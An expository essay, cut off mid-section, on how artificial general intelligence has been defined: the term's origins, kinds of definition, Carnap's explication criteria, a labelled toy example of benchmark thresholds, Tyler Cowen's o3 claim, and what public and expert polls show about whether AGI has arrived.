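# How to Define Artificial General Intelligence, and Who Should Decide

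## What AGI means and what it takes to define it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to an AI system that can do many kinds of task. Its ability is normally measured against that of humans, but people agree on little else. Some use the term for a system that could do most paid work, others for one with the mental range of an educated adult, and others for one well beyond any human being. The differences matter because companies, investors, courts and governments act on claims that AGI is near or already here. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a model called Astra and said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Some older definitions had been met several years earlier, as Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), while others require abilities that today's systems still lack.

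Generality is the breadth of a system's abilities, while superintelligence is a level of ability far above that of humans. A system can have either without the other. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) were general, though barely articulate.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper that University of Maryland researcher Mark Gubrud wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would each make military rivalry unstable. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it,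 and "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud cared whether these machines could replace people in work such as running a mine or planning a battle, and he did not require them to work like a brain or be conscious.

The term did not spread from there. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broadly capable AI, provisionally titled “Real AI”. Goertzel thought that title too controversial and asked friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested “Artificial General Intelligence”. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives less. “Strong AI” was already in use, but he thought its opposite, “weak AI”, was unfair to the builders of strong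 chess programs. Philosophers also used “strong AI” for the thesis, discussed by John Searle, that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only when someone pointed it out to him some years after the book. He has never thought the name perfect. He concedes that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea what “intelligence” means.

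The name "AGI" caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the name was a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University and an AGI researcher, writes in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that “a new brand is in need for an old dream”. By his account, this was because the founders of AI had aimed to build machines comparable to the whole human mind, but their most ambitious projects failed, and respectable researchers avoided the subject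 for a long time.

In that period AGI named a direction of research, so researchers didn't need to specify when it would be achieved. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Defining AGI became a more serious problem when people started to treat it as a milestone that somebody could announce. By then the meaning had also changed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who say AGI nowadays mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

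### Short definitions that measure different things

An arrival claim, a public statement that AGI has been achieved, needs a definition that a system can pass or fail. The best-known one is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”. The test is paid work, with autonomy as a separate condition, so a system that did the work but needed a person to check each step would not qualify. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as “AI systems that are generally smarter than humans”, which mentions neither work nor autonomy. A system that gave brilliant advice but could not carry out a project alone might meet this definition but not the Charter's.

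Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask instead whether an AI can “match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult”. They look for mental abilities and deliberately leave out motor skills and specialised economic know-how. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, define intelligence without reference to humans, as “an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments”. This definition makes intelligence a matter of degree and sets no threshold for AGI.

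Legg and Hutter reached their wording after gathering “70-odd” definitions of intelligence, not of AGI: 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Wang mentions a later survey that found hundreds. Legg and Hutter found the same features recurring in their collection: intelligence belongs to an agent dealing with an environment, involves success at some goal, and depends on adapting to different goals and surroundings. They concede that it is difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively correct. The recurring features do not help much in judging a claim that AGI has arrived, because a person can accept all of them and still not know how much intelligence, over how wide a range, is enough.

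### Kinds of definition

Part of the confusion comes from people treating different kinds of definition as if they were competing definitions of the same kind. Philosophers classify definitions in several ways. *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings* (Swartz, 1997) lists seven kinds. Four kinds matter for AGI.

A definition can report how people use a term, as dictionaries do. *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), gives a definition of this kind, describing AGI as a system with “general, human-level (or beyond) ability to learn, reason, and apply knowledge”. Such a definition can be wrong, and examples of people using the term differently count against it. When usage varies, an accurate report has to say so, as Stanford HAI does by adding that people mean different things by “human-level” and that no universally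 accepted test exists.

A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), a person who stipulates a meaning does not claim that it matches earlier use, so earlier use cannot refute the definition. OpenAI's Charter signals that its definition of AGI is a stipulation with the words “by which we mean”. A stipulation causes confusion when readers take it for a report of how the term is already used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that this happens with most definitions of AGI, which are phrased as descriptions but are stipulations with unstated parameters.

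An operational definition specifies the test or measurement that decides whether a term applies. The psychologist Edwin Boring gave a famous one in 1923, quoted in Legg and Hutter's collection: “Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests.” Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game has often served as another, and Hendrycks and colleagues make their own definition of AGI operational with a score from 0 to 100%. Operational definitions are attractive because two people who run the same test should get the same verdict. But if intelligence simply is whatever the tests measure, as in Boring's version, nobody can ask whether the tests miss some of it.

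The remaining kind is explication, and most serious attempts to define AGI belong here whether or not they use the word.

### Carnap's four requirements, and Wang's use of them

In 1950, while developing a theory of probability, the philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap described explication, a procedure that replaces an inexact everyday concept with a more exact one. It keeps the central uses of the old concept and stipulates the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from mathematics. Mathematicians need pairs in which order matters, so they define the pair (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This works because two such sets are equal exactly when the pairs have the same first item and the same second item. The definition has odd side effects and isn't what anyone had meant by "pair", but that is no objection to it because it meets the mathematicians' need.

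Since the starting concept is vague, nobody can call an explication correct in the sense of capturing that concept exactly, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* explains. It can be better or worse, and Carnap set out four requirements for judging it, which Wang quotes in *Working Definition*. In paraphrase:

1. Similarity: the new concept should serve in most cases where people have used the old one, though considerable differences are allowable.
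2. Exactness: the rules for its use must be exact enough to give it a place in a system of scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: it should help in stating many general truths, such as empirical laws.
4. Simplicity: it should be as simple as the other three requirements permit.

Wang applied these criteria to the definition of artificial intelligence. As he reads similarity, an ordinary human must meet the definition, or it describes something other than intelligence. Nonhumans must also be able to meet it, since people talk sensibly about intelligent animals and even extraterrestrials, but it should not be so wide that a program for sorting lists qualifies. An exact definition cannot explain intelligence through "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" unless those are defined first, which is no easier. With a fruitful definition, a research team can tell which features of the human mind it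 has to reproduce and which it can ignore. Wang values simplicity because simple concepts are easier to use.

He then sorted existing definitions by the respect in which the machine must resemble a person. Some require a similar brain structure and others human-like behaviour. He thinks both are too tied to humans, since a machine can fly without flying like a bird. Others go by problem-solving capability, and the OpenAI Charter would fall in this group. Wang asks which problems require intelligence. If the answer is “those that only a human mind can solve”, then a problem no longer counts once a machine solves it, and AI becomes whatever nobody has done yet. Definitions by separate functions, such as planning or perception, have in his view split the field into parts that do not fit together. Wang prefers a general principle and defines intelligence as “adaptation with insufficient knowledge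 and resources”. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that success at tasks should count for somewhat more, partly because that is closer to how people speak of animals and human experts, which in Carnap's terms is an appeal to similarity.

Wang points out that if intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines can obviously come to exceed humans, because their set keeps growing while ours stays roughly the same. If intelligence is instead a set of principles that we have understood well enough to build in, he sees no room for a superintelligence beyond our comprehension. That conclusion is open to doubt, but it shows that a definition can settle in advance what seemed to be a question about the future.

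Carnap's four requirements conflict, so they don't determine the best definition by themselves. Wang acknowledges that the final choice is a kind of weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights subjectively. Those weights depend largely on what the definition is for. Wang wants a goal for people who build AI. Chen (2026), who applies the same requirements to six definitions of intelligence, wants a fair comparison between humans and machines, and so objects most to definitions made to fit humans.

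The similarity requirement is especially awkward for AGI because the old concept has changed. A definition close to what Goertzel meant in 2002 will differ from what many people mean now. The philosopher Peter Strawson also objected to the whole method. He held that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one does not solve the problems people had with the everyday concept; it is, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, “to change the subject”. An accountant who asks whether AGI is here may want to know if her job is safe, and she could not learn that from a score for memory and reasoning, however exact. The objection does not rule out explication, but it means that anyone who offers one must say which question it is meant to answer.

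### What “better than humans at most cognitive tasks” leaves open

Many definitions of AGI come down to some version of this phrase, which is harder to check than it sounds. Aguilera Briones finds that a near-identical wording leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The word “most” adds a fourth, the required share.

The reference class is whoever the system is compared with. It could be the median adult, the median member of a profession or the best expert alive. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly compare it with one well-educated individual, not with the combined knowledge of all such individuals, which no person has.

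In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, among other tasks. Robots kept struggling with physical objects, and common definitions of AGI then lost their connection with the physical world, Mitchell told Scientific American. The list of tasks changed because machines were bad at some of them. Google DeepMind's 2023 proposal for levels of AGI did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must perform to count as general, according to the same article.

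Conditions include time, tools, outside help and cost. Small changes in wording here can greatly change experts' forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates are of little use as forecasts now, but they are 69 years apart for two descriptions that many readers would take as equivalent.

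A toy example with invented numbers shows how the settings work. One system and three reference classes receive scores out of 100 on each of ten tasks. "Professional" means the median person who does that task for a living.

| Task | System | Median adult | Professional | Best expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a report | 90 | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Translate a letter | 95 | 10 | 85 | 93 |
| Solve algebra problems | 97 | 40 | 88 | 96 |
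| Write a short program | 88 | 5 | 75 | 97 |
| Answer tax questions | 84 | 30 | 78 | 94 |
| Identify a rash from a photo | 80 | 20 | 76 | 92 |
| Plan a month's project | 62 | 50 | 74 | 90 |
| Learn an unfamiliar game | 58 | 55 | 70 | 91 |
| Recall a client's history | 52 | 50 | 81 | 93 |
| Fold laundry | 15 | 85 | 92 | 98 |

The system beats the median adult on nine tasks, the professional on six and the best expert on two. Whether it is “better than humans” at enough of them then depends on the required share:

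| Reference class | Tasks won | More than half | At least eight in ten | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 9 of 10 | yes | yes | no |
| Professional | 6 of 10 | yes | no | no |
| Best expert | 2 of 10 | no | no | no |

The same system gets a yes under three of the nine combinations and a no under six. Changing the other settings can also change the answer. If laundry is removed from the list as not cognitive, the system beats the median adult on every remaining task, so the answer becomes yes even under the strictest share. If the professionals get twice as long and their scores rise to 86 on tax questions and 83 on rashes, the system beats them on four tasks instead of six, which is no longer "most". If one compares average scores instead of counting wins, the system falls short of the professionals, with 72.1 against their 79.9, although it beats them on six tasks out of ten.

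The right-hand column may describe ten different experts, so no single person need match all of it. A definition with that reference class sets a bar that every living person might fail, which conflicts with Wang's reading of similarity. Using the median adult instead can set the bar too low, since a system shows little by writing programs better than someone who has never written one. Fixing all the settings makes the definition more exact, in a sense Carnap liked, because it leaves fewer admissible readings of the phrase. But exactness alone gives no reason to prefer one set of settings to another.

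### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about AGI tend to run together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

Records of usage help answer what "AGI" means or should mean, and so do Carnap's requirements, once someone has said what the definition is for. Test results do not settle the question, because two people could agree on every number in the invented table and still disagree about whether the system is AGI. Their dispute is verbal if it would end once they dropped the word and described the scores instead.

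Nobody can say whether a system is AGI without specifying what the term means. Once the meaning is fully specified, the question is empirical and sometimes easy to answer. It can also be hard, because a test may fail to measure the ability it is supposed to measure. Researchers call the degree to which a test succeeds at this its construct validity.

Anyone can stipulate a meaning of AGI for their own purposes, as OpenAI did in its 2018 Charter. The company's 2026 principles put less weight on AGI than the Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), and in *Our principles* OpenAI says it is prepared to update its positions as it learns more. Such changes are unremarkable in a company's own mission statement, but they matter more when other people's rights depend on the word, as they have in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and could in a statute. Aguilera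 Briones therefore asks of any proposed definition who wrote it, who stands to gain from how it classifies systems, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. He allows that an interested author can still write a good definition, just as a firm can write a sound safety standard for its own products, but the public has reason to want someone else to check it.

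## The view that common judgement settles what counts as AGI

On one view, AGI exists once people in general say that it does, and their judgement is the only check on anyone's definition. Certain music became jazz when musicians and listeners came to hear it as jazz, without anyone certifying it. AGI would arrive in the same way, with no committee to set a threshold and no test to pass.

### A test, and a prediction about words

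Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" He refused to answer it by studying how people use the words, because the answer would then have to come from "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll", which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a game. A man and a woman, hidden from an interrogator, type answers to questions, and the interrogator tries to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

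Turing partly supports the view that common judgement decides, although he dismissed polls in the first paragraph of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". The judge in his imitation game is an ordinary person with no scoring key. He also predicted that by about the year 2000 usage and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could say machines think without expecting to be contradicted. He thought the original question, whether machines can think, was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and expected it to fade away without any proof as people changed how they talked.

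Turing's remarks on the sceptics of 1950 help to explain why he could scorn a poll and still care about how people use words. People had seen thousands of machines, most of them ugly and each useful for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. The way they talked was therefore poor evidence about machines nobody had yet seen. People who have lived among capable machines for years are better placed to judge. Turing also noted that human beings cannot prove that other people think and instead rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". A believer in common judgement can say that AGI will have arrived when people extend a similar courtesy to a machine and nobody finds it odd.

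Something like the predicted change has happened, about a quarter of a century late. In July 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 adult US citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. 33% answered better, 29% worse and 25% about the same, so 87% accepted the premise that AI thinks. Although some who answered "worse" may have meant that it doesn't think, and people tend to go along with a pollster's wording, few editors in 1950 would have printed the question seriously.

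### How far use can fix a meaning

The philosophical argument for common judgement starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which holds that for a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. "Dog" means dog only because English speakers use it that way, and if they all began using it differently, its meaning would change. The argument seems to apply easily to "AGI". The term's inventors never fixed its meaning, and if everyone began calling some system AGI, nobody has found a hidden essence that a critic could cite to show they were wrong.

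How people use the word "poisonous" settles what it means, but not which mushrooms are poisonous. A whole village can speak perfect English, call the death cap safe, and be wrong. So even if use settles what "AGI" means, it doesn't settle whether AGI is here unless people's judgement also helps determine whether a system is AGI.

Common judgement does settle what counts as some things. A banknote is money because people accept it as money, and a joke is funny if it amuses people able to understand it. Philosophers call concepts like "funny" response-dependent, and their usual example is colour. On a response-dependent account, to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal light. Normal observers in daylight therefore cannot all be mistaken about whether something is red, although a single observer at dusk can be.

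The best version of the common-judgement view says that a system is AGI if ordinary people who have used it for a long time, on many kinds of task, would judge that it has the general ability they expect of a capable person. One attraction of this view is that developers cannot train a system on the questions, because millions of users make them up as they go. The judgement also addresses what many people want to know, which is whether they can deal with the system roughly as they would with a competent colleague. And because the view defines AGI by ordinary judgement, it almost automatically meets Carnap's requirement of similarity.

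But someone has to specify what "ordinary people", "a long time" and "many kinds of task" mean, just as with the terms in "better than humans at most cognitive tasks". Someone also has to decide whether the judges should know how a language model works. Turing observed that people stop being impressed by a machine's performance once they learn the method behind it, because any such method strikes them as "really rather base". These choices turn the view into an operational definition with human judges as the measuring instrument, much like the imitation game. It may be a good definition, but it no longer avoids the need for someone to set the terms.

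### Knowing it when you see it

The economist Tyler Cowen made a judgement of this sort in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. OpenAI had just released o3, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. "I think it is AGI, seriously," Cowen wrote. He told readers to ask it lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks: "Maybe AGI is like porn — I know it when I see it." He also did not think the question mattered much. He expected people to take a long time to learn to use AGI properly, and he expected no significant change in securities prices.

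In a follow-up, Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), he listed some of the questions he meant: why the novelist Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee, and why the painter David Burliuk's early works cost more than his late ones. He had discussed the Burliuk question with the man at the centre of the market for the painter's work. He thought even human experts had a hard time matching o3 on these questions. He conceded that it got some things wrong and that quite simple questions could trick it, and added, "I don't mind if you don't want to call it AGI."

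The range of subjects is impressive, and no calculator or chess program could have attempted any of them. But all three questions ask for a short, well-informed essay, so none would show whether o3 could run a project for a month or remember last week's client. Someone who judges by recognition tests only what he happens to try, and Cowen tries the sort of thing that interests him. His last remark also makes the dispute partly about the word "AGI", since he cared about what the model could do and did not insist on the label.

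Other close observers of AI did not recognise the same model as AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied almost at once, calling Cowen's argument "half-assed" in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* (Marcus, 2025). Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, wrote "I really don't know" whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, given the trouble with definitions (quoted on 20 April in Willison, 2025). He suggested "Jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that it often takes human expertise to find out where they can be trusted. Cowen, Marcus and Mollick all knew far more about AI than most people, and they reached three different verdicts within days of the release.

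*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats that score as "conclusive disconfirmation" of Cowen's claim. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles meant to test whether a model can handle problems unlike those it has met before. The post also grants that a human-level score would not have shown human-level general intelligence. So the low score rules out AGI only for someone who already holds that AGI must be able to solve such puzzles, and Cowen had never agreed to that. If someone relies on recognition alone to identify AGI, no test result can refute him, and the only thing others can hold against his judgement is that most people disagree with it.

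The line that Cowen borrowed comes from Potter Stewart, a US Supreme Court justice, who used it in 1964 to explain how he told obscene films from others. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the court adopted a test that depends partly on how "the average person, applying contemporary community standards" would see the work. The test still relied on common judgement, but specified whose judgement and by what standard. In 1987 the court added that one part of the test, whether a work has serious artistic or scientific value, does not depend on how widely the local community accepts the work. American law thus uses common judgement for some parts of its definition of obscenity but not for another.

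### Who can tell gold from fool's gold

Hilary Putnam's essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) gives people who appeal to common use a reason to accept expert judgement over common judgement. Most people who buy and wear gold cannot reliably tell it from a good imitation, but they are ready to defer to people who can. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because somebody in his linguistic community knew the difference. Use does help to fix the meaning of "gold", but that use includes deferring to experts, so a popular vote on whether a particular ring is gold would ignore how the voters themselves use the word.

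Putnam went further and argued that even experts can be wrong. He imagined pieces of metal that Archimedes could not have distinguished from gold with any test of his time, but that modern chemists could. On Putnam's account, those pieces were never gold, even if every Greek goldsmith would have called them gold. Something is gold because of its nature, and people were talking about that nature long before anyone could describe it.

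AGI may not have experts of this kind. One test of whether speakers defer to experts is whether they accept correction. The philosopher Tyler Burge (1979) described a patient who thinks that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. When the doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, the patient gives up the claim rather than replying that he was using the word in his own sense. If a woman says that the chatbot on her phone is AGI, it is unclear whose correction she would accept, or should. AI researchers are the obvious candidates, but they disagree about both the definition and the cases. Psychologists know how to measure human abilities but have no special authority over a term that engineers invented. The companies know their systems best but have money at stake. If Marcus told her that she was wrong and Cowen told her that she was right, she would have no settled way to choose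 between them.

Some researchers do have relevant expertise. They can tell whether a high score came from answers that had leaked into a model's training data, or whether a system finished a job without hidden help, and it is sensible to defer to them on such points. But their measurements don't determine how much a system must do to count as AGI. Similarly, an assayer can measure a ring's gold content, but that doesn't establish how much gold it needs to be sold as gold. British jewellers may sell an alloy that is 37.5% gold as 9-carat gold, and that figure was not a discovery of chemistry.

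Putnam's further claim applies to "AGI" only if general intelligence has a hidden nature. If Wang is right that intelligence is a single principle, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, then the public and most experts could all be wrong about today's systems, as the Greeks could have been about gold. If general intelligence is instead a set of loosely related abilities, "AGI" is more like "vehicle" than like "gold", and deferring to experts on the word would mean deferring to their conventions. Their authority over the word would then be weaker, and it would make more sense to ask how everybody else uses it.

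### What polls of the public have found

The British research company Public First came close to asking the question directly in two online polls in March 2023. Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,052 American adults for *What does the public think about AI?*, and report in their summary that 28% believed human-level AGI had already arrived. The body of the report gives 21%, but the parallel British report, on 2,003 adults, also gives 21% in a passage worded the same way, so the American figure is probably 28%. Either way, a sizeable minority already thought AGI existed, two years before Cowen did and when only a third of American adults had used ChatGPT.

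It is harder to say what these people meant by AGI. When the pollsters asked which abilities would make an AI as intelligent as a human, 47% of Americans chose holding a conversation, 43% creativity and 40% discovering a new scientific idea, while 12% said an AI could never be that smart. Britons most often chose the ability to feel emotions (49%), which explicit definitions of AGI, such as Gubrud's from 1997, usually leave out. A Briton and an American who disagree about whether AGI is here may therefore be judging different abilities, such as feeling emotions and holding a conversation.

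Dupont and colleagues also asked which things AI could already do at a human level. Only 54% of Americans picked chess, a quarter of a century after Deep Blue beat the world champion. People tend to tick too few boxes on such lists, so the true figure may be higher. Even so, public knowledge of what machines can do was well out of date on a question with a known answer.

Other pollsters deliberately let the public supply the meaning. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. They asked respondents to guess how many years away "the first artificial general intelligence" was, and asked the same about "human-level AI" and "artificial superintelligence". They defined none of the three terms because they wanted a baseline of how people understand them, according to Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the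 AIMS Survey*. Among those who did not answer "never", the median was two years for AGI and five years for each of the others.

This poll comes closer than the others to a study of how lay people apply the term. Judging by the order of the answers, the typical respondent seems to take "general" to mean something less than "human-level", whereas many published definitions treat the two as the same. Taken at face value, the answers also put the arrival of AGI in the middle of 2025, within months of Cowen's post. But nobody asked respondents what they had pictured, and many may not have seen the phrase before. Wording affected other answers in the same survey. Of those with an opinion, 71% agreed that they supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% agreed that they opposed it. The two figures add up to more than 100%, which suggests that some people agreed with both statements.

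Larger and more recent surveys ask about AI in general. The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 what technology comes to mind when they first think of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, 6% generative AI or language models, and 3% search engines. These answers are first associations rather than definitions, so they reveal less about what people take AI to be than the title suggests. The survey also found that about half of the adults did not use chatbots, which bears more directly on common judgement. If judges must have long experience of the systems, about half of US adults could not yet serve.

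On 7 April, YouGov (2026) told 1,000 Americans that tools such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs, then asked them what the letters stand for. Of these, 34% correctly answered "large language model" and 48% were not sure. Even among people who use AI every day, only 41% got it right. This is weak evidence against lay judgement, since plenty of people use "DNA" correctly without knowing what the letters stand for. But it does show that much of the public doesn't know the field's vocabulary, and it would be surprising if "AGI" were much better understood.

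In its July 2026 poll, YouGov asked respondents to compare AI with people, which is closer to what a definition of AGI requires. The margin of error was about four percentage points.

| AI compared with | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| People, on questions of factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| People, on questions that need complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| People, on questions that need creativity | 25% | 37% |
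| The average college professor, at thinking | 30% | 29% |
| Donald Trump, at thinking | 52% | 19% |
| Joe Biden, at thinking | 51% | 17% |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist, at thinking | 23% | 27% |

The first three rows give a crude but plausible cognitive profile, in which the public rates AI highest on facts and lowest on creativity. The other rows show that the answers depend heavily on whom AI is compared with. Far more people put AI ahead of the two presidents than ahead of the average professor. The answers also partly reflect people's opinions of one another, since each party's supporters were much more likely to say that AI thinks better than the other party's supporters than to say that it thinks better than their own.

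People who use AI a lot were more likely than people who rarely or never use it to rate it above humans on facts, reasoning and creativity. A defender of common judgement will say that heavy users are better judges because experience has taught them what the systems can do. But people who already think highly of AI are also more likely to use it, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. A trial could do so by giving a random half of a group several months' use of a system, on tasks they did not choose, and then asking everyone whether it has the general ability of a capable person. If the users' answers converged, and still agreed when the question was reworded, the idea that AGI is response-dependent would have real support. There would be no common judgement to appeal to if the users still disagreed as much as Cowen, Marcus and Mollick do.

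### What polls of experts have found

If the public lacks experience, one might poll specialists instead. Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis did this for definitions of intelligence, in a survey whose first results appeared in 2018 as *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*. They collected 567 responses from people in AI and other fields, asking how far they agreed with published definitions and why. Of the definitions of machine intelligence, Wang's did best, with more than half of respondents agreeing with it.

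A majority for one definition of intelligence is useful in a field that has argued about the word since the 1950s, but a large minority of respondents did not agree with the most popular definition. Respondents could rate only the definitions Monett and Lewis gave them, so a different list might have produced a different winner. Monett and Lewis also asked about intelligence, not about how much of it makes a system AGI.

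In autumn 2023, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked experts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of the 231 who answered, 45% thought it likely, 49% thought it unlikely, and 6% did not know. An expert could have answered "unlikely" because she doubted that machines would achieve AGI by then or because she doubted that her colleagues would ever agree on a definition. The question does not distinguish these two doubts, which call for different responses.

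Samples of experts also have weaknesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that researchers who are hopeful about the field may be overrepresented. It also describes how quickly expert opinion can change. In a 2022 survey, the median respondent gave machines an even chance of reaching high-level machine intelligence by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, the date was 2047. ChatGPT had become famous between the two surveys, so some of the change probably came from what respondents had learned. But a definition based on expert opinion might need to be revised just as quickly.

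### What a majority can establish

A respectable argument for trusting majorities comes from the Marquis de Condorcet. He showed in 1785 that if each voter is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the voters judge independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. But if each is right only 45% of the time, those figures fall to about 16% and almost zero.

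Polls about AGI fail to meet Condorcet's conditions. People who read the same headlines and company announcements do not judge independently. The chess answers give some reason to doubt that respondents are usually right about what machines can do. Most seriously, the theorem assumes that everyone is answering the same question. If one respondent takes AGI to mean a machine that can converse and another takes it to mean a machine that can feel, adding up their answers does not help settle either question.

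Polling on consciousness provides a clearer example of the gap between acceptance and accuracy. Clara Colombatto, a professor at the University of Waterloo, summed up a study of lay opinion by saying that most experts deny that current AI could be conscious, but "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". Neither the public's belief nor the experts' denial determines whether language models have experiences. The same is true of anything a system can do, such as carrying out a month's work unaided.

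Voting on a definition raises a different difficulty, because people are often better at using a word than at defining it. Someone asked to define "chair" may mention four legs but still call a swivel chair a chair. A survey of agreement with definitions therefore measures what wordings people like, and this is only indirect evidence even of how they use the term. If the aim is explication, popularity is evidence only of similarity to the existing concept, and a definition can be popular because it is vague enough for everyone to read their own meaning into it. Monett and Lewis's survey shows which definition its respondents accepted most readily, but not whether Wang's principle is what makes a mind intelligent, or whether two people who accept it would classify the same machine in the same way.

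For some purposes, however, acceptance is what matters. A lexicographer reporting what "AGI" means in 2026 has no better evidence than how people use the word. A research group that needs a shared label to compare results can vote on one, because any clear choice will serve as long as everybody keeps to it. Courts sometimes need to know how the public understands a term. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that whether "Booking.com" is a generic name depends on whether consumers take it for one, and the evidence included a survey in which about three-quarters of respondents identified it as a brand.

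A buyer who sued over a product advertised as AGI could raise a similar question. The court would want to know what ordinary customers took the advertisement to promise, and a careful poll would be good evidence of that. People who had tested the product would have to judge whether it could do what the advertisement promised. If a statute used the word to decide who owes what to whom, even a perfect record of usage would not settle whether the usual meaning was a good one to write into law, or whether the people it would affect had a right to help choose it.

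## The view that those affected should share in setting the definition

Defining AGI requires deciding which abilities count and how much of each is enough. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that these are partly decisions about what people should value, and that engineers and psychologists have no special right to make them. They want the people who will live with the consequences to take part. They would consider an opinion poll inadequate because it records what people already mean by the term without letting those people discuss what a definition is for.

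### The value choices inside a definition

Philosophers call a concept thick if it describes and evaluates at once. Calling a dog's owner cruel, for example, both describes how he treats the dog and condemns it. Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, take their account of thick concepts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who applied it to intelligence. On her account, facts guide the use of a thick concept, its use supports conclusions about what to do, and people's interests and values determine which things fall under it. The word "intelligent" seems to fit this account. A teacher needs evidence to call a pupil intelligent, and the label can help the pupil get into a selective school. The label also reflects abilities that somebody had reason to value, such as algebra rather than calming a frightened toddler.

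Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that AGI inherits this feature from intelligence, and that values also enter because people must decide which technologies are worth building. They looked for such choices in about a dozen influential accounts of AGI and human-level AI.

Economic value is the clearest case. OpenAI's Charter refers to economically valuable work, and in 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of paid jobs that machines could do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar suggested testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months, a test that gives no credit for looking after one's own children. "Levels of AGI," a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, rejects purely economic definitions and calls for tasks that people value for other reasons, even if those tasks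 are harder to measure.

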